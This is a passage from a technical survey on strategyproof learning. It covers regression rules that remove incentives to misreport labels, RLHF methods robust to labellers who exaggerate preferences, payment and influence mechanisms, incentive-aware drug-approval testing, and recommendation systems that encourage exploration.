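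A strategyproof rule can't divide *t* among the participants. Chen and colleagues proved that, if the other reports stay the same, each participant's prediction equals their own report within some range and doesn't change outside it. So when someone has a positive residual and their label rises by one unit, their residual also rises by one unit. The sum of all the residuals rises by only one unit too, so on average over many sets of labels, only one person can have a residual. That person's residual is *t*, and the squared error is *t*², *d* + 1 times the optimum.

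Drawing a strategyproof rule at random doesn't help, because the bound applies to the average error of each rule in the draw. Economists call such a lottery *universally strategyproof*, since participants have no reason to lie even if they know which rule the learner drew.

### Lotteries that make lying pointless on average

The learner can do better with a weaker guarantee. A randomized rule is *strategyproof in expectation* if nobody can reduce their expected loss by lying, although someone who knew the result of the random draw might still want to lie. To choose a single number, Feldman and Wilf use the mean half of the time and a randomly chosen participant's report the other half.

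Suppose the labels are again 0, 0 and 3, and the third person reports 9. Half of the time, the learner uses the mean, and the lie raises it from 1 to 3. This reduces the person's error by 2, for an average gain of 1. One time in six, the learner uses the person's own report, and the lie increases their error from 0 to 6, for an average loss of 1. The person therefore gains nothing on average by lying. The rule's expected squared error is 1.5 times the optimum for any set of labels, and Feldman and Wilf prove that no other rule of this kind has a better guarantee.

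Huang and colleagues generalise this to *d* coefficients with a method they call *partial interpolation*. The learner draws *b* participants and, among the models that fit their reports exactly, chooses the one with the smallest squared error over all participants. It draws the *b* participants one at a time, with probability proportional to leverage. After each draw, it recalculates the leverage of the others, given that the model must fit the reports already drawn. This favours people whose features differ from one another.

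A participant with leverage *h* is drawn with probability *b*/*d* × *h*, in which case a lie of size δ leaves them worse off by δ. If they are not drawn, they can still influence the remaining fit. This influence averages (*d* − *b*)/*d* × *h*, counting it as zero when they are drawn, so the expected gain from lying is at most that amount times δ. The expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain if *b* is at least half of *d*.

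Drawing more people than necessary makes the model less accurate, because the ratio for a given *b* is at most (*d* + 1)/(*d* − *b* + 1). The learner therefore sets *b* to *d*/2 if *d* is even, and otherwise chooses at random between the two nearest whole numbers. The resulting ratio is

2 − 1/(⌈*d*/2⌉ + 1),

where ⌈*d*/2⌉ is *d*/2 rounded up. This is below 2 for any number of coefficients, and Huang and colleagues prove that it is the best possible guarantee if people want to minimise their expected absolute error.

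| Type of rule | Best guarantee, *d* = 1 | Best guarantee, *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategyproof | 2 | 11 |
| Strategyproof in expectation, if people care about absolute error | 1.5 | 1.83 |
| Strategyproof in expectation, if people care about squared error | 2 | 11 |

The lottery therefore helps much more in larger models, but it isn't always more accurate. In the electricity example, its expected squared error is 13.4, compared with 10 for the leverage-weighted rule.

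### Why the gain disappears under squared error

The lottery no longer prevents lying if people care about their squared error, because slightly reducing a large error then helps them more than a small new error hurts them. With the labels 0, 0 and 3, the third person can lower their expected squared error from 5 to 4.5 by reporting 4.5 instead of 3.

No other lottery has a better guarantee than *d* + 1 in this case. Consider again the *d* + 1 participants whose predictions add up to zero. If honesty is always best, a participant's expected squared error must grow at a rate of twice their expected residual as their label rises. The expected residuals add up to *t* under every rule. After averaging over many sets of labels, the total squared error therefore grows at a rate of 2*t* and equals *t*², the same as without a lottery, though randomising can change how the error is divided among participants.

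Squared error is the only power of the error for which this happens. If people cared about the cube of their error, for example, another lottery by Huang and colleagues would reduce the ratio for 10 coefficients from 11 to about 10.1. A learner is unlikely to know which power its participants care about. The leverage-weighted rule works without this knowledge, as long as people prefer a prediction closer to their label to one further away on the same side. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*.

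### Limits of the guarantees

Even that assumption can fail. A store manager who needs 28 coats but wants 88 has a peak at 88. A strategyproof rule gives that manager no reason to report 28, because it only ensures that people report the prediction they want. People may also care about other people's predictions or about the coefficients themselves.

The features must be public and impossible to fake. Under the leverage-weighted rule, a shop owner who needs 2 kilowatts and gets a forecast of 1 could double the forecast by claiming twice the floor area.

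Using the median of the reported labels removes the incentive to lie if each participant has only one label, but not always if someone has several. Suppose one person has the labels 0, 4 and 4, and another has 0 and 0. The median of all five is 0. If the first person reports 4 three times, the median becomes 4 and their total absolute error falls from 8 to 4. For such cases, Dekel and colleagues propose a rule without payments that is approximately strategyproof and has a total loss of at most about three times the optimum, but it works only for some simple kinds of model. They also show that, with payments, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism can make the possible gain from lying as small as the learner likes, with high probability, given enough data.

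The ratios are for the worst possible labels, and they can be much lower on ordinary data. For 100 normally distributed labels, the median's squared error is only about 0.6% higher than the mean's. The ratios also measure how well the model fits the participants' own labels, which doesn't directly show how well it will predict new cases.

The lotteries also require that the coefficients can take any value. Huang and colleagues leave open whether similar guarantees exist for constrained coefficients or for nonlinear models such as neural networks. Learning from people's preferences needs different rules, because labellers may want to change how the model treats everyone.

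## Learning from human preferences when labellers want to steer it

Companies train chatbots partly on people's comparisons of responses, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some labellers don't read the responses, to save effort. Others may read carefully and still give false answers, to steer how the chatbot behaves for all its users.

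### From comparisons to rewards

The learner first fits a reward model, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability of choosing A over B = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the scores, or rewards, that the model gives the two responses. If A's reward is higher by 1, the labeller picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. The learner finds the rewards that make the observed choices most likely, then trains the chatbot to give responses with high rewards.

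The fitted rewards therefore depend on how consistently people choose. Two labellers may both prefer detailed responses, but the one who picks them 88% of the time appears to care twice as much as the one who picks them 73% of the time, so anyone can appear to care more by choosing more consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an inconsistent labeller may also have no settled preference.

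### How overstating a preference pays

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who misreport their preferences to influence the trained model. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Suppose Asha cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. A balanced response scores 0.5 on both features, while a dry one scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The learner fits a separate reward model for each person and picks the response with the highest total reward across both models.

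| Response | Value to Asha | Value to Ben | Honest total | Value Asha claims | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dry | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Asha gets the dry response by pretending to dislike warmth. To do this, she only has to pick the dry response over the other one 68% of the time instead of 56%.

The method in this example is called Pessimistic Social Welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to make the worst-off labeller as happy as possible, has the same weakness. If Asha claims that the balanced response is worth nothing to her, the learner treats her as the worst-off labeller.

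A single labeller who lies can greatly reduce total welfare. Suppose ten labellers each value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. B is also full of emoji, which none of the eleven cares about. If the eleventh labeller claims to like emoji enough to slightly outweigh the other ten people's preferences combined, the learner picks B, and total welfare falls from 10 to 0.01. The paper proves that with Pessimistic Social Welfare, the loss can be almost as large as the range of possible rewards allows. This worst case requires a feature that nobody cares about and a learner that accepts reports of very strong preferences.

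### Why no strategyproof method can promise much

With *k* labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case. For ten labellers the limit is 10%, and collecting more comparisons doesn't raise it. If no response has a negative value for anyone, a learner can reach 1/*k* on average by picking one labeller at random and following that person's preferences.

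Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the limit by treating an election as a special case of RLHF. Each candidate becomes a possible response with a feature of its own, so labellers can rank the responses in any order. A strategyproof way of training the model would also be a strategyproof way of choosing a winner. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three candidates can win and the rule doesn't use chance, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

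Suppose one of ten labellers is the dictator and values A at 1 and B at 0.99. The other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The dictator's choice, A, wins and gives a total welfare of 1, although B would have given 9.99. A rule that only chooses between two fixed candidates avoids dictatorship, but it can't choose a third candidate even if everyone prefers it.

Lotteries have the same limit. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed candidates. For example, ten labellers might have ten different favourites, each worth 1 to one labeller and almost nothing to the rest, and share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Letting a randomly drawn labeller decide produces a total welfare of about 1, while the shared second choice would produce 9.9. If there are many candidates, the two-candidate rules will hardly ever pick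 the shared second choice.

### The pessimistic median

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict what the model can do and accept approximate strategyproofness. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps. (An MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a labeller's choices most likely.)

1. Estimate each labeller's weights on the features from that person's comparisons alone.
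2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the labeller used. Its radius shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.
3. Pick one set of weights from every labeller's region and take the median of each feature separately. Repeat this for all possible picks to get a set of possible medians.
4. Score each way the model could behave by the possible median that makes it look worst.
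5. Train the model to behave in the way that has the highest of these worst-case scores.

Suppose the learner can set detail and warmth anywhere between −1 and 1, and three labellers have the following weights.

| Feature | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Warmth | −3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If the learner knew these weights exactly, it would set both features to 1, because both medians are positive. A labeller who agrees with the sign of a median gains nothing by misreporting, and one who disagrees can only move the median further in the direction they oppose, as with medians in regression. So the rule is strategyproof when the weights are known exactly.

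Now suppose the learner's estimate of each weight can be off by up to 1.2. The median weight on detail could then be anything from −0.2 to 2.2, and the safest setting is 0. Labeller 2 would prefer 1. By claiming a weight of 3 instead of 1, this labeller raises the median to 2 and its lowest possible value to 0.8, so the learner sets detail to 1. Labellers therefore still have some reason to exaggerate when the estimates are imprecise.

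The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a labeller's gain from lying is at most

constant × κ × √((*d* + log(*k*/δ)) / *n*),

where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons per labeller. Ignoring the logarithm, this is of order κ√(*d*/*n*), so four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. κ measures how poorly a labeller's comparisons cover the things the model might do. If the two responses in each pair are nearly always equally warm, the learner finds out little about that person's taste for warmth, and κ is large. Similar guarantees for honest data only require the comparisons to cover the best behaviour. Here they have to cover every possible behaviour, since a lie could lead to any of them. At least labellers cannot change κ themselves, because the learner chooses the comparisons.

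The "constant" can be large because it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. The factor arises because choices that nearly always go the same way give little information about the strength of a preference. If rewards can be as large as 5, it is about 150.

The loss of average welfare compared with the best possible model is at most

constant × √(*d* × log(*k*/δ) / *k*) + constant × *k* × κ′ × √((*d* + log(*k*/δ)) / *n*),

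where κ′ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The same bound holds if labellers exaggerate in ways that are best for them whatever the others do.

The first term measures the loss from using a median. In the table, the median weight on warmth is positive, but the three labellers together would be better off without warmth. This loss disappears as the number of labellers grows only if the population's median and average preferences are the same, as in a symmetric distribution, although the bound implies that it always does. If 60% of people have a weight of 1 on warmth and 40% have a weight of −3, the population's median is 1 and its average is −0.6, so hiring more labellers doesn't close the gap.

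The second term contains a factor of *k*. To keep this term constant when going from 10 labellers to 100, the learner needs 100 times as many comparisons from each. The bound may be too pessimistic here because the proof adds up the estimation errors of all the labellers.

The algorithm also makes the strong assumption that the learner can set every feature independently of the others. This rules out the election examples, where giving one response more often means giving another less often. Real features are often linked. For instance, a more detailed response is usually longer. Without independence, labellers can manipulate the median even if the learner knows everyone's reported weights exactly. Suppose the choice is again between the balanced and dry responses, and three labellers have weights on detail and warmth of (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0). The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, which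 favour the balanced response. The first labeller slightly prefers the dry one, and can get it by claiming not to care about warmth, which lowers the median weight on warmth to 0.

All of these guarantees rest on proofs and not on tests with labellers.

### When every label is a plain vote

A result from August 2026 seems to contradict the finding that labellers can manipulate RLHF. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study standard RLHF, which pools all labels without recording who gave them. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training. Under these assumptions, the trained model on average affects everyone's welfare exactly as if it settled each choice by copying a randomly chosen labeller's label.

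Suppose labellers always pick the response they prefer, even if only slightly. Each label is then a vote, and a false vote can only move the model towards the response the labeller likes less. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF with such labels becomes a strategyproof voting rule.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, by contrast, an honest Asha would pick the dry response only 56% of the time. The more often she picks it beyond that, the further she moves the model in her direction. The paper proves that in this case a labeller always gains more by exaggerating more, so she gains most by picking her preferred response every time.

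So both results imply that a labeller should always pick the response she prefers, but they differ on whether this is honest. It is honest if a label only states which response is better, but a lie if the frequency of her choices is supposed to express how much better it is. Decisive labellers also have little room to exaggerate, since someone who honestly picks one response 99% of the time can add only one percentage point.

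Plain votes are strategyproof because they leave out how strongly people feel, but this also lowers welfare. In the table above, two of the three labellers favour warmth, so the vote moves the model towards it, even though the third dislikes it more than the other two together like it. In the worst case, drawing a labeller at random loses almost all of the achievable welfare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues examined how much welfare the strategyproof rule would lose on four existing datasets of people's choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses (2,387 people in the last). They estimated each person's preferences and calculated the outcomes under different rules. The strategyproof rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, because the datasets did not have a minority with strong preferences opposed by a majority with mild ones. Real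 people made these choices, but the researchers applied the rules afterwards, so the data contain no attempts to manipulate the rules.

The result also holds only if the model reflects the balance of votes between two responses. If the model can choose among many responses and always gives the one with the highest reward, labellers can gain by lying even when labels are plain votes.

### Limiting a group's influence

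Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, study models that choose in this way. The response with the highest reward is then the one with the best average win rate against the others, which is equivalent to the *Borda count* voting rule. Suppose three labellers rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B has the best average, so RLHF always gives B. The three supporters of A can make A win by claiming that C is better than B, because this lowers B's average. If the model only had to choose between B and C, the same lie would hurt them by making C win.

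Kim and colleagues propose choosing each response with probability proportional to its lowest win rate against any rival. A labeller's favourite response wins all of that labeller's comparisons, so this win rate is the largest share of labellers who could have the response as their favourite.

| Response | Average win rate, honest | Average win rate, after the lie | Proposed probability, honest | Proposed probability, after the lie |
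|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 43% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 40% | 29% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 0% | 29% |

With honest labels, the proposed probabilities match the shares of people who like A and B best. The lie that makes A win outright under RLHF reduces A's probability with the proposed method.

The method limits how overrepresented a group can become, though it isn't strategyproof. If a share *w* of the labellers have the same favourite, lying can raise that favourite's probability to at most (*w* + 1)/2. This limit is weak for small groups, since 10% of labellers could in principle give their favourite a probability of 55%. But it is usually tighter than this. For example, if the group's favourite wins only 20% of comparisons against its strongest rival, the limit is about 18%.

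To test manipulation, Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. A program generated 100,000 comparisons from the rankings and simulated one group lying to promote its favourite film. On average, the simulated lies raised that film's probability of being recommended by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and by 0.09 points under a version of the new method that leans slightly towards popular films. However, proportionality makes recommendations less popular. The fully proportional version's choice beat a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF.

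### Charging for influence

The learner could also let people influence the model and charge them for it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) study this in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, for customers such as the departments of a company, or several hospitals in a city, that share one model and the cost of training it. Each group submits a reward model and states how many members it has. The learner maximises the total value to all members, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

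The learner puts all rewards on a common scale, so a group can't gain influence by multiplying its own by ten. But a group that sees some value in every response, and doesn't value them all equally, always gains by understating the value of the one it likes least. Sun and colleagues therefore charge each group for the loss it causes the others, using an adapted Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment.

Suppose one hospital values response A at £10,000 and B at £5,000, and another values them the other way round. The initial model gives each response half the time. The penalty is £10,000 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial model. The table shows what happens to the first hospital if it claims B is worth nothing.

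| First hospital's report | Probability of A | Value of the model to it | Charge | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | £7,500 | £310 | £7,190 |
| B is worth nothing | 62% | £8,110 | £1,220 | £6,890 |

Without the charge, the lie would have gained the hospital £610. With the charge, the hospital's net benefit equals the total benefit to both hospitals, minus the penalty and an amount that its report cannot change. The learner already maximises the total benefit minus the penalty, so the hospital does best by reporting its true values. The mechanism is therefore strategyproof for both preferences and size, and honest groups never lose by taking part.

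In tests on fine-tuned language models, groups could gain by lying without the payments, and the payments removed that incentive. The tests used reward models in place of real customers. The charge suits customers better than hired labellers, who expect the learner to pay them. The exact guarantee assumes that the learner finds the best model, while real training only approximates it, but Sun and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately best when the reported preferences contain small errors.

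### Rewarding accurate labellers with influence

Instead of money, the learner can pay in influence over later rounds. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, extend a method of this kind that they presented in 2025. Their example is a navigation app that asks drivers which of two responses about traffic is right. Each driver gives a probability, and the app trains its model on a weighted average of the reports. Road sensors later show which response was correct, and the app updates each driver's weight:

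new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where α sets how fast weights change. Drivers want to have as much total weight as possible over time. Honesty is best, as under the quadratic scoring rule.

Changing the form of the update can reward drivers for misreporting. The standard Hedge algorithm instead multiplies the weight by exp(−η × average squared error), where η plays the role of α. If η is 1, a driver who thinks there is a 70% chance of congestion maximises their expected weight by reporting about 81%. Another common approach estimates the truth from the reports, so drivers can gain weight by siding with the majority. Using the median does not reward lying in this setting, but the system then can't learn to follow the most accurate driver.

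Hao and Duan prove that, with *N* drivers and *T* rounds, the regret compared with following the best driver throughout is at most 3√(*T* × log(*N*)/2). For 50 drivers, this bound is an average extra squared error of 0.13 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.013 after 100,000. A better driver who joins late can still catch up. With α set for 1,000 rounds, a newcomer who starts with a tenth of a rival's weight but has a squared error 0.1 lower overtakes the rival within about 390 rounds.

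They tested the method by fine-tuning language models on existing datasets, where it outperformed the alternatives. Such data cannot show how drivers would behave if they were competing for influence. The method also works only if a correct answer eventually becomes known, which never happens when people disagree about how warm a chatbot should be. It also assumes that people want influence for its own sake. A driver who wants to keep traffic off one particular street could build up weight with honest reports and then use it for a single lie.

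## Drawing conclusions from who chooses to take part

When supplying data takes a lot of money or effort, the decision to supply them is informative too. A drug company must pay for a clinical trial before it can sell a new drug, and it usually knows more about the drug than the regulator does. If it pays, it must think the drug has a reasonable chance of approval, and the regulator can use this when interpreting the trial's result. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who spends months on a feature that the employer will test on users.

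Researchers call this *principal-agent hypothesis testing*. The regulator is the learner and the company is the participant. In the basic model the company can't influence the trial's result, so it only chooses whether to run the trial. (Persuading patients to join is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a $10 million trial that leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million on the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective, although the test is the same.

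A regulator can prevent this by making the test stricter when the prize is larger. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) shows that the regulator can keep out undesirable applicants by setting the probability of a false approval equal to the cost of the trial divided by the benefit of approval. In the example, that probability is 10% for the small prize and 1% for the large one.

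### A bound on false approvals

Companies are often unsure whether their products work. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) shows what a regulator can conclude when such a company applies for approval. The company pays *C* for a trial. If the trial's p-value is at most τ, the regulator approves the product and the company earns *R*. The p-value is the probability that a useless product would do at least as well in the trial by chance, so a useless product is approved with probability at most τ.

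The company runs the trial only if its expected reward covers the cost. By its own beliefs, the chance of approval must therefore be at least *C*/*R*. The chance that the product is useless and passes anyway is at most τ. Dividing the second probability by the first gives

probability that an approved product is useless ≤ τ*R*/*C*.

Suppose a trial costs £1 million, approval is worth £100 million and τ is 0.0025. The company will run the trial only if it believes it has at least a 1% chance of approval. At most 0.25 percentage points of that chance can come from a useless product passing by chance, so the probability that an approved product is useless is at most 25%. The regulator has done Bayesian inference without choosing a prior, knowing only that the company believed the trial was worth paying for.

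The company's beliefs may be wrong, but a second version of the result doesn't depend on them. If 1,000 companies run trials on these terms, they spend £1 billion and need 10 approvals to break even. Even if every product were useless, the regulator would approve only 2.5 on average. So unless the companies lose money overall, at most a quarter of the expected approvals are false. Bates and colleagues argue that drug companies can't be systematically losing money on trials, because they stay in business. The argument is weaker for any one type of drug, because companies could cover losses on that type with profits from another.

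The share of false approvals can jump as the test gets easier. In one of the paper's examples, with the same cost and prize, 1% of companies have a product with an 80% chance of working, and the rest know that theirs is useless. Just below a threshold of 0.01, only the companies with the promising products apply, and fewer than 3% of approvals are false. At 0.01, the others would break even by applying, and if they all do, about 93% of approvals are false. Companies have many useless drugs they could test, since they abandon an estimated 30,000 candidates for every one that reaches the final stage of trials. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend a threshold of about *C*/4*R*, which keeps the bound at 25%.

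### What this implies for drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally expected two successful trials. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each trial, so it has a 0.0625% chance of passing both. The table compares the two-trial standard with a single trial that a useless drug has a 0.5% chance of passing, assuming a total cost of $50 million either way.

| Value of approval | Expected profit on a useless drug, two trials | Bound on false approvals, two trials | Expected profit on a useless drug, one trial | Bound on false approvals, one trial |
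|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | −$49 million | 1.25% | −$45 million | 10% |
| $10 billion | −$44 million | 12.5% | $0 | none |
| $100 billion | $13 million | none | $450 million | none |

For the $100 billion drug, the formula gives an upper bound of 125% under the two-trial standard, which rules nothing out. By the *C*/4*R* recommendation, the standard is 20 times too strict for a $1 billion drug and five times too lenient for a $100 billion one.

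In February 2026, FDA officials Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus supporting evidence would normally be enough, replacing the two-trial default. If one trial costs $25 million and a useless drug passes it 0.5% of the time, the bound for a $1 billion drug is 20%. If a useless drug passes 2.5% of the time, the bound gives no assurance. The supporting evidence should reduce the risk, but the model can't be used to calculate by how much.

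The FDA can still ask for two trials. The reasons quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* include an unclear mechanism, a short-term or indirect outcome, and a flawed trial, but not the drug's expected revenue, which makes an enormous difference in the model.

### Doubtful and cautious companies

Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, work out how doubtful a company can be about its product and still apply. Suppose a trial costs £10 million, approval is worth £25 million and a useless product has a 20% chance of approval (τ = 0.2). The company needs a 40% chance of approval to break even. Even if the test recognises every useful product, the company will apply only if it thinks its product is at most 75% likely to be useless. At 75%, useful products contribute 25 percentage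 points to the chance of approval and useless ones 15, so 37.5% of approvals are false. The simpler bound on that share is 50%.

With large prizes, applying reveals much less. In the £100 million example, a company might apply even if it thinks its product has only a 0.75% chance of working. The bound falls only from 25% to 24.8%, so nearly all of the protection comes from the strict test.

False approvals are rarer when companies dislike risk, because they need more confidence before they apply, and when useless products earn less after approval. Shi and colleagues consider a drug that would earn $50 billion, a trial that costs $200 million and a test that useless drugs pass 0.5% of the time. The simple formula gives no useful bound on false approvals in this case. If a useless drug would earn only $800 million, the bound is 56%, and if companies are also highly risk-averse, it falls to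 31%. But a regulator that relies on companies' caution has to judge it correctly. A regulator that overestimates it will approve too many useless products, while underestimating it may make the test so strict that nobody applies.

### Letting companies choose their test

The regulator can offer companies a menu of licences instead of setting one test for everyone. In the 2022 paper by Bates and colleagues, companies choose how their permitted profit will depend on the trial's result. For a trial that costs $10 million, a company might choose a licence to earn up to $200 million if the p-value is at most 0.05, or up to $1 billion if it is at most 0.01. A useless product earns at most $10 million on average under either licence, so the company can't expect to profit from it.

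The permitted profit divided by the trial's cost is an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 for a useless product. The paper proves that a menu of licences protects the regulator in the worst case exactly when every licence on it has this property. Such menus can also make approval easier. If a drug's market is worth only five times the cost of the trial, the company can choose a test that useless drugs pass 20% of the time.

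These menus keep out companies that know their product is useless, but they don't give stricter tests to companies with serious doubts. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) designs menus that do. Suppose 1% of useless products and 40% of useful ones pass a strict test, while 10% and 80% pass a lenient one. Approval is worth £100 million, and the regulator sets a different total cost of entry for each test, perhaps by requiring a deposit. The table shows each company's expected profit.

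| Company's belief | Strict test, costing £8 million | Lenient test, costing £30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 80% likely to be useless | £0.8 million | −£6 million |
| 20% likely to be useless | £24.2 million | £36 million |

Each company chooses the test that the regulator would want it to take. If the companies' beliefs are accurate, 9% of approvals are false among the doubtful companies and 3% among the confident ones. If the doubtful companies had taken the lenient test, a third of their approvals would have been false.

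The menu works because a confident company gains more from the lenient test than a doubtful company does. If we graph expected profit against the company's doubt, each test is a straight line that slopes down, and the company picks the test whose line is highest at its level of doubt. With many tests, the highest parts of these lines form a convex curve. Shi and colleagues prove that every menu that sorts companies by belief has this structure. Proper scoring rules have it too.

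If the regulator can also set the reward, sorting costs almost nothing. In the example, it could reduce the lenient test's reward to £56 million and its cost to £12.7 million. Confident companies would then earn only £60,000 more than if the regulator offered just the strict test. But a company that chooses the wrong test also loses only £60,000, so a small misjudgement could undo the sorting.

When the market sets the reward, as it does for drugs, sorting is more expensive and may not work for the most confident companies. Making a test more lenient attracts confident companies more than doubtful ones only if it raises the approval rate more for useful products than for useless ones. The regulator also has to know how often useful products pass each test.

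A company could also state in advance how large an effect it expects. Under some standard e-values, any company with a useful product expects to earn more by claiming a larger effect, so it has a reason to exaggerate. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, constructs rewards that are higher when the result is close to the claimed effect and lower when it is close to zero. If results follow a normal distribution, a company with a useful product does best by stating the effect it really expects, even if nobody knows how variable the results are.

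### Useful products that nobody submits

A strict test also discourages companies with useful products from applying. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) count the loss of these products as an error too, and let companies choose how many patients to recruit. They assume that each company knows how good its product is. At a critical threshold, a company whose product is exactly as good as existing ones would just break even by applying. If the test is stricter than this, only companies with better products apply, so there are no false approvals to prevent, and making the test even stricter only keeps out more useful products.

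For a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion, they put the critical threshold between 0.1 and 0.2. The usual threshold of 0.05 could therefore discourage companies from pursuing useful drugs that earn less than average. However, if companies are unsure whether their products work, as in Bates and colleagues' model, some ineffective drugs will be approved even when the threshold is set below the critical one.

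A regulator that looks only at completed trials could misjudge the effect of relaxing the test. Companies with slightly better products start to apply, and many of those products fail. The failure rate among useful products in trials can then rise, even though a larger share of all useful products gets approved.

### Unknown costs and repeated attempts

All these calculations need *C* and *R*, and estimates of *C* vary widely. For a $10 billion drug under the two-trial standard, the bound is 12.5% if the trials cost $50 million and 3.1% if they cost $200 million. Hossain and colleagues use a typical fixed cost of about $650 million for cancer drugs, but this includes research. A company that has already paid for the research will ignore that money when deciding whether to run a trial, so including it would make the bound too low. A company with a useless product would also choose the cheapest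 trial that the regulator accepts.

The basic model assumes that a useless product earns as much as a useful one after approval. In practice, insurers may refuse to pay for a useless product and patients may sue, so the true share of false approvals may be lower than the bound.

Selective reporting makes the bound too optimistic. Suppose a company in the £100 million example measures 20 independent outcomes in one trial and reports only the best. A useless product then has a 4.9% chance of passing instead of 0.25%, and the company's expected profit from testing it is £3.9 million. If the company instead repeats the whole trial and pays the full cost each time, each attempt counts as another trial in the break-even calculation, and the 25% bound still holds.

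A company might also watch the results come in and stop when they look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design contracts that allow this. The regulator keeps a running score of the evidence, which starts at 1. For a useless product, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game, so it has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10 and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. If entry costs $10 million, the regulator could offer $50 million when the score first reaches 10 and another $500 million when it first reaches 100. A useless product would then earn at most 50/10 + 500/100 = $10 million on average, no matter when the company stops.

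Such contracts don't protect against invented data. Ramdas calls strategic data manipulation "arguably impossible to handle" and assumes that the regulator can verify the experiment.

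## Getting self-interested people to try uncertain options

A company that pays for a trial still needs patients to take part, and patients usually want whichever treatment looks best beforehand. Restaurant sites and navigation apps have the same problem. Somebody has to eat at a new restaurant before the site can rate it, but that person takes the whole risk of a bad meal and later diners get most of the benefit. Researchers call trying an uncertain option to learn about it *exploration*, and choosing what looks best now *exploitation*.

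The learner could pay people to explore. Kremer, Mansour and Perry showed in 2014 that it can also use its information about how earlier users fared, which the next user doesn't have. If it usually recommends an option because earlier users did well with it, people have a reason to follow its advice even though the advice is sometimes an experiment.

### A worked example

Suppose option A is worth either 0.8 or 0.2 to everyone who chooses it, with equal odds. Option B is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Nobody knows the true values, but everyone knows the odds. A is worth 0.5 on average and B is worth 0.4, so the first user tries A.

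If the site published the result, the second user would try B only if A had proved poor. Half the time A proves good, and then nobody finds out whether B is better. So the site keeps the result private and only gives advice. It recommends B whenever A proved poor, and with probability *q* when A proved good. The table shows what the second user should believe when told to choose B.

| Result for A | Chance of this result and the advice "B" | Value of A | Average value of B | Gain from following the advice |
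|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Good | 0.5 × *q* | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Following the advice is rational if the gains outweigh the losses:

0.5 × 0.2 ≥ 0.5 × *q* × 0.4, so *q* ≤ 1/2.

At *q* = 1/2, the advice "B" means that A is poor with probability 2/3, so A is worth 0.4 on average, the same as B. A slightly lower *q* would avoid relying on how people break ties. People have a clear reason to follow the advice "A", because the site gives it only when A is good.

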